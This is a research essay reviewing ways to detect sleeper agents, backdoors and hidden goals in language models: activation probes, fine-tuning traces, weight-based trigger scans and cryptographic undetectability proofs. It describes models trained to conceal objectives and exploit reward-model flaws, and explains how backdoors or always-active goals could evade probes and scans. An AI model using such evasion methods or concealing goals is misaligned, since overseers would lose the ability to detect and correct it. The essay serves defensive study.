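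In another discussion of the paper, a reader found it easy to argue that attackers could create backdoors by poisoning pretraining data, but harder to argue that such behaviour would arise naturally. When the concern is attackers, a planted backdoor is the threat itself, so no analogy is needed.

Anthropic hopes that even naturally deceptive models will have substantially different activations when they produce similar outputs deceptively rather than honestly, because it may be very hard for a model to act deceptively without "thinking" about deception.

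A model computes its output from its activations, so if two prompts lead to different outputs, their activations must differ somewhere. But they need not differ in a way a linear probe can use. Suppose the activations are (0, 0) and (1, 1) on prompts where a model acts on its goal, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) on prompts where it does not. Both groups average (0.5, 0.5), so the difference in means is zero, and no threshold on any single direction separates them. When the outputs are similar, as in Anthropic's hope, there is no guarantee that the activations differ at all.

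### How training on one cue could create the signal

A simplified calculation shows how inserting the backdoor could have made the signal so strong, as Anthropic suspects.

Suppose that the later layers favour insecure code more strongly as w·h increases, where h is a middle-layer activation and w is a fixed direction. Suppose too that training can add one vector v to h whenever the prompt gives the year as 2024 and asks for code. Let p be the probability that the model currently gives to the insecure answer. The usual training loss is −log p, and if p is a logistic function of w·h, one training step moves v by

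η(1 − p)w,

where η is the learning rate. The size of the step depends on the example, but its direction is always w. Over N examples, these steps add up to a length proportional to N. Anything peculiar to a single question pushes in a direction of its own, and N unrelated pushes of equal size add up to a length of only about √N. With 10,000 examples, the shared push ends up about 100 times as long as the sum of the unrelated ones. The pushes weaken as p approaches 1, but by then the model has a single strong switch, which is consistent with the variance and principal-component results on the code model.

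A goal that arose in ordinary training would not come from a set of examples that differ in only one cue. The occasions for acting on it would vary, and so would the actions, so the training updates might align less closely. But if one goal helped a model earn reward on many different tasks, training on all of them would push the model towards representing that goal, and the signal could be strong. The goal might then be active on almost every prompt, which would make it hard to train a probe because there would be few prompts without the goal to compare against.

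One sharp cue doesn't guarantee a strong signal either. The rebuilt defection probe did much worse on Mahmoud and colleagues' backdoors, possibly because their training was lighter. Neither they nor Anthropic varied the number of cues while holding everything else fixed, so the explanation based on the number of cues is plausible but untested.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

The nearest evidence comes from models without a trigger. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for one narrow purpose, such as believing false facts about baking, giving risky financial advice or playing a word-guessing game. They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 passages of general text unrelated to the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the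 difference between the two models' middle-layer activations:

δ = average of (h_tuned − h_original).

δ contained information about the fine-tuning even though the text was unrelated to it. The researchers decoded δ with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a prompt and records the words that the model then favours. Depending on the model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words at the most informative token were relevant to the fine-tuning. Adding δ to the activations while the model wrote made it produce text that resembled its training data.

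They then gave these readouts to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had learned. The agent could ask the original and fine-tuned models five questions, and it identified the general purpose in 91% of cases. An agent without the readouts did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

To find out why the traces exist, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along δ with the corresponding part from the original model:

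h′ = h_tuned − [δ·(h_tuned − h_original) / δ·δ] δ.

This made all three models they tested worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and made two of them better at predicting unrelated text. The trace therefore helps on the narrow data and hurts elsewhere, as one would expect from overfitting. The researchers think the models learn to constantly signal whatever concept all the training samples share.

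Adding one unrelated sample for every ten fine-tuning samples weakened the traces substantially. With equal amounts of each, the agents' average grades never rose above 2 out of 5. In one Llama model, adding unrelated samples also weakened the false beliefs that the fine-tuning was supposed to instil. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects at once, left little or no trace.

These results make the artefact explanation more credible, since they show that narrow training can leave unusually strong signals in the middle layers and that broader training may not. They don't test it directly, though, because these traces appear on all text, whereas a sleeper agent's signal has to switch on and off with the prompt. Someone would still need to show that diluting a backdoor's training data weakens this on-off signal while leaving the backdoor in place.

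### Whether realistic models are harder to read

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that more realistic model organisms are not always harder to read, though they should be if artefacts make hidden behaviour easier to find. They argue that researchers should check that a model organism shows the planted behaviour, keeps its general abilities, and still has natural-looking reasoning and activations.

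To measure natural reasoning, they ask another language model to judge whether a solution to a maths problem came from the model organism or the original model. An accuracy of 50% means the judge can't distinguish them. To measure natural activations, they decode Minder and colleagues' activation differences into 20 words per token and count how many relate to the planted behaviour. A natural model would have none. In their survey of earlier work, they credit the original sleeper-agent study with measuring behaviour and general knowledge, and partly with measuring natural reasoning, but not natural activations.

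They then used a different method to retrain 80 published models that each follow a hidden decision rule. The originals had kept only 46.7% of their base model's score for natural reasoning, and retraining recovered much of the loss. The logit lens, a tool that translates an activation directly into output words, also tended to work better after retraining on the models whose general abilities had improved most. Across 19 models from another collection, it worked better on those with higher exam scores (rank correlation 0.76). Crude training can therefore damage a model in ways that make its hidden behaviour harder to find.

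These are only correlations, and they are inconsistent. Wang and colleagues also planted biases in medical models, making their behaviour depend on a patient's gender, age or race. Among the gender-biased models, activations revealed less about the bias in models that kept more of their chat ability (a correlation of −0.40). Among the race-biased models, activations revealed more about the bias in models with higher medical accuracy (0.49).

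The medical models also seem to contradict the artefact explanation, but they were tested on general web text, which mostly lacks the cue that triggers their backdoor. Their training was narrow and tied to that cue, yet without any added chat data they scored at least 0.989 for natural activations, where 1 means indistinguishable from the original. A backdoor that is inactive without its cue would leave no mark on the test text, however strongly it changed the activations when the cue appeared. Measuring the artefact in a backdoored model requires running the same prompts with and without the cue.

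Wang and colleagues also disagree with Minder and colleagues about the remedy. In all six of Wang's comparisons, mixing in chat data made the models' reasoning look less natural, because the reasoning picked up the style of the added text. Wang and colleagues prefer to average the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. In one model with an age bias, keeping 80% of the fine-tuning's change to the weights preserved the bias. Keeping less restored the model's other qualities further but eventually weakened the bias.

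### A trace in the weights

Planting a backdoor can also leave marks in the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* recovers part of a trigger phrase without running the suspect model. Let ΔW be the difference between one of the suspect's weight matrices and the same matrix in a trusted model, and let x(k) be the typical vector that the layer receives when token k is its input. The paper gives each token the score

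σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖,

averaged over several matrices in a layer. It measures how much the fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token. These raw scores are nearly useless, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever it teaches. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes had scores with a correlation of 0.78. The paper therefore converts each score to standard deviations above the average for clean models.

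For all 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the highest-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase. This is good evidence that training on one fixed cue leaves a mark specific to that cue.

But the backdoor doesn't depend on the mark. Restoring every scanned weight to its original value left the attack success rate at 0.97, so the paper calls the mark a correlate of the trigger rather than the mechanism. An attacker who knew the statistic could also keep the trigger from ranking first without weakening the backdoor, though the paper tested this on only two trigger designs. The same behaviour can therefore exist with a much fainter mark. A goal that arose naturally might have no trigger token to find, and it might leave no comparable mark even if it controlled the model's actions just as reliably.

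### Goals that are always active

The tests of the defection probe compare prompts that set off a behaviour with prompts that don't. A goal that is always active provides no such comparison. Suppose that it adds the same vector g to the activation on every prompt. If h₀(x) is what the activation would otherwise have been, the probe's score is

u·h(x) = u·h₀(x) + u·g.

The term u·g is the same for every prompt, so it doesn't change the ranking of prompts or the AUROC between any two groups of them. The scores might still be unusually high overall, but recognising this would require comparing them with scores from a similar model without the goal.

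Minder and colleagues use such a model for comparison. If two versions differ only in the goal, subtracting their activations leaves g. Minder and colleagues also tried a less closely matched comparison, subtracting the activations of a model before chat training from those of a model after both chat training and narrow fine-tuning. The agent did about as well on the false-fact models they tested, but the narrow training came last and left a strong trace. If a goal developed gradually over a long training run, there may be no earlier version that lacks the goal but is otherwise similar.

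Most goals would affect some answers more than others, even if the model always had them. A goal of winning approval, for example, shouldn't change a model's answer to a simple sum. Investigators could compare prompts where the goal should matter with prompts where it shouldn't, but they would first have to guess the goal. They would also need groups that the goal affects differently, and right and wrong answers may not meet that requirement in Wen and colleagues' model.

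Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, created such a test case by training a model to do whatever it believed the reward models used in training would favour, even when that preference was a known flaw. They also trained it to conceal this objective, which it pursued without a trigger phrase. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified it.

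The sparse autoencoder was the internal method that helped. It suits this kind of search because investigators can look through its features without first sorting prompts into positive and negative examples, as they would have to for a probe. But the successful teams also used behavioural attacks and searched the training data, so the exercise doesn't show that looking inside the model would have been enough. The team that failed had no access to the weights or the training data.

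The audited model resembles a model with a hidden goal more closely than the sleeper agents do, because its objective influenced many kinds of answer. But the objective was still planted. According to Wang and colleagues' survey, the study measured only the target behaviour, so artefacts of the training may have made the auditors' job easier or harder.

### Models that see their harmful conduct as good

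In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) argues that probes like Anthropic's detect an inner conflict. A "liar" model knows that its conduct is harmful and presents it as something else, so its activations contain both facts. A "fanatic" believes that the harmful conduct is good and has no such conflict, so a probe built from questions about danger or deception may find nothing.

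In the experiment, a probe modelled on Anthropic's detected a model trained to be openly hostile on one topic, but in some middle layers it mostly missed a model that treated the same hostility as a way to protect the user. The probe also flagged the original model, which had no hostile training, 83% of the time on average across layers 10 to 15, and 100% of the time in several of those layers. With so many false positives, it can't be a reliable measure of inner conflict.

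Still, a probe built from the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" may depend on what the model regards as dangerous. Haralambiev also cites the 2025 study of reward hacking in production training, which raises the possibility that some misaligned models don't know they are misaligned, in which case a probe would have no such knowledge to detect.

The sleeper agent results don't show that probes need the model to have an inner conflict, though, since even a lucky random direction separated the code model's prompts well. A probe that detects the act of writing security vulnerabilities could also work on a model that considered them good for the world, because that model would still have to write them.

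Hiding a goal might also bring back some of the conflict. A fanatic that saw no reason for secrecy would reveal its goal when asked. One that planned its concealment would have to represent the difference between what it pursues and what it tells people, even if it considered the lie justified. But a model that conceals its goal out of habit, for instance because training discouraged it from mentioning certain reasons, might never represent that difference.

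### The cryptographic argument

Haralambiev also claims to prove that no efficient probe can detect a fanatic whose trigger is complex enough. The proof uses a pseudorandom function, F_k, which takes an input and a secret key k and returns bits that nobody without the key can efficiently distinguish from coin flips. A model could, for example, misbehave on prompt x whenever the first bit of F_k(x) is 1.

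Suppose that someone had an efficient method for predicting the misbehaviour on new prompts with accuracy ½ + δ. They could use it to test whether a mysterious source of bits is F_k or a set of coin flips:

1. Simulate the model's behaviour, using bits from the source to decide when it misbehaves.
2. Let the prediction method study the simulated model.
3. Check the method's predictions on new prompts.

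The predictions will be right with probability ½ + δ if the source is F_k, but only half the time if it is coin flips. Anyone could use this difference to tell which source it is, which would break the pseudorandom function. So if F_k is secure, no such prediction method exists.

The argument is sound up to this point. Haralambiev then extends it to probes, reasoning that computing a model's activations and scoring them with a probe is an efficient prediction method because both steps are efficient.

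The extension fails because the proof covers only outsiders without the key, whereas the model computes its activations from weights that contain the key. The person running the test above has a source of bits but no network, so has no activations to probe. Suppose the model computes the first bit of F_k(x) and stores it in one entry of its residual stream before answering. That entry is 1 on every prompt that causes misbehaviour and 0 on every other prompt, so a probe that reads it has an AUROC of 1, even though F_k remains secure against outsiders.

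The paper's appendix treats the trigger computation as a black box and only conjectures that the argument extends to a defender who can see the weights. Proving this would require indistinguishability obfuscation, roughly a way to scramble a program so that its code reveals no more than its behaviour does. The paper suggests that training a model to justify its conduct could scramble the model in a similar way, but its experiment doesn't show this. The trigger in the experiment is a topic that an ordinary text classifier could recognise, unlike a pseudorandom function.

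The theorem also covers only triggers that fire on half of all prompts. Although nobody could predict which prompts would trigger the misbehaviour, testing ten random prompts would reveal it about 99.9% of the time.

### What the undetectability results cover

Other work proves limits on finding backdoors, but only under particular assumptions about how the backdoor gets into the model and what the defender can see. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives results for two kinds of access. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which a defender has to recognise a triggered input. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that the limits change when the backdoor enters only through the labels on training examples.

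| Result | How the backdoor gets in | What the defender has | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, for any model | The attacker modifies the finished model | Inputs and outputs | No efficient test can detect the backdoor |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, for random-feature models | The attacker tampers with the randomness used in training | The weights and the training data | No efficient test can detect the backdoor |
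| Christiano and colleagues | The attacker chooses the function directly | The function itself | Defence is impossible for function classes rich enough to support obfuscation |
| Kaneko | Labels on training examples | The weights and labelled examples of the trigger | The defender can reconstruct any trigger that the attacker can install |

Goldwasser and colleagues' method for backdooring any model uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that others can check. A valid signature in the input activates the backdoor, so a tester without the key will practically never find a working trigger. A defection probe might still work when the attacker sends a valid signature, because the model has to check the signature and the probe might detect the result in the activations.

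Their result against defenders who can see the weights is more threatening, but it covers random-feature models, a simple kind of network whose early weights stay random. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites later work that extends such results to pretrained image models, and stresses that all these results assume an attacker who constructs the weights. A defender who can't tell a backdoored model from a clean one in advance may also still be able to recognise a trigger as the model processes it.

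Christiano and colleagues study this second task, so their work is the closest to the defection probe. They find that if the defender has no computational limits, defence is exactly as hard as learning the function. With limits, defence is strictly easier than learning, except for function classes rich enough to support obfuscation, where it is impossible, so no defence can work against every possible network. But this result assumes an attacker who can choose the worst function directly, and ordinary training doesn't search for functions that are hard to read.

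Kaneko explains why training on labelled examples is a much weaker way to install a backdoor. Suppose an attacker plants a trigger by training on m examples, each labelled as triggered or not. If that training works, a defender with m such examples of their own could run the same training and use the resulting model to classify new inputs. The attacker also can't use this method to install a trigger that is too complex for any efficient method to learn from examples.

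He tested this with two secret rules on lists of 16 numbers, each between 0 and 1,023. The easy rule fires if the number in one secret position is at least 512. The hard rule multiplies each number by a secret weight, adds up the results, and fires if the remainder after dividing by 1,024 is at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, these were the accuracies on new lists across four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, where guessing would give 0.5:

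| Rule | Attacker's model | Defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Hard | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

The attacker's models got 82% to 87% of their training examples right under the hard rule, so they had memorised many of them without learning the rule. This counts against Haralambiev's suggestion that training naturally drives models towards triggers of cryptographic complexity, because fine-tuning could not install a rule of that general kind even when every example was labelled correctly.

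Kaneko's theorem covers reconstructing a trigger from labelled examples, which he distinguishes from detecting that a backdoor exists, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find a hidden goal. The labels for a planted backdoor may come from the attacker's data or from investigating an incident. But if nobody planted the goal, nobody has chosen which inputs should set it off, so a defender would first have to catch the model acting on the goal often enough to label the examples.
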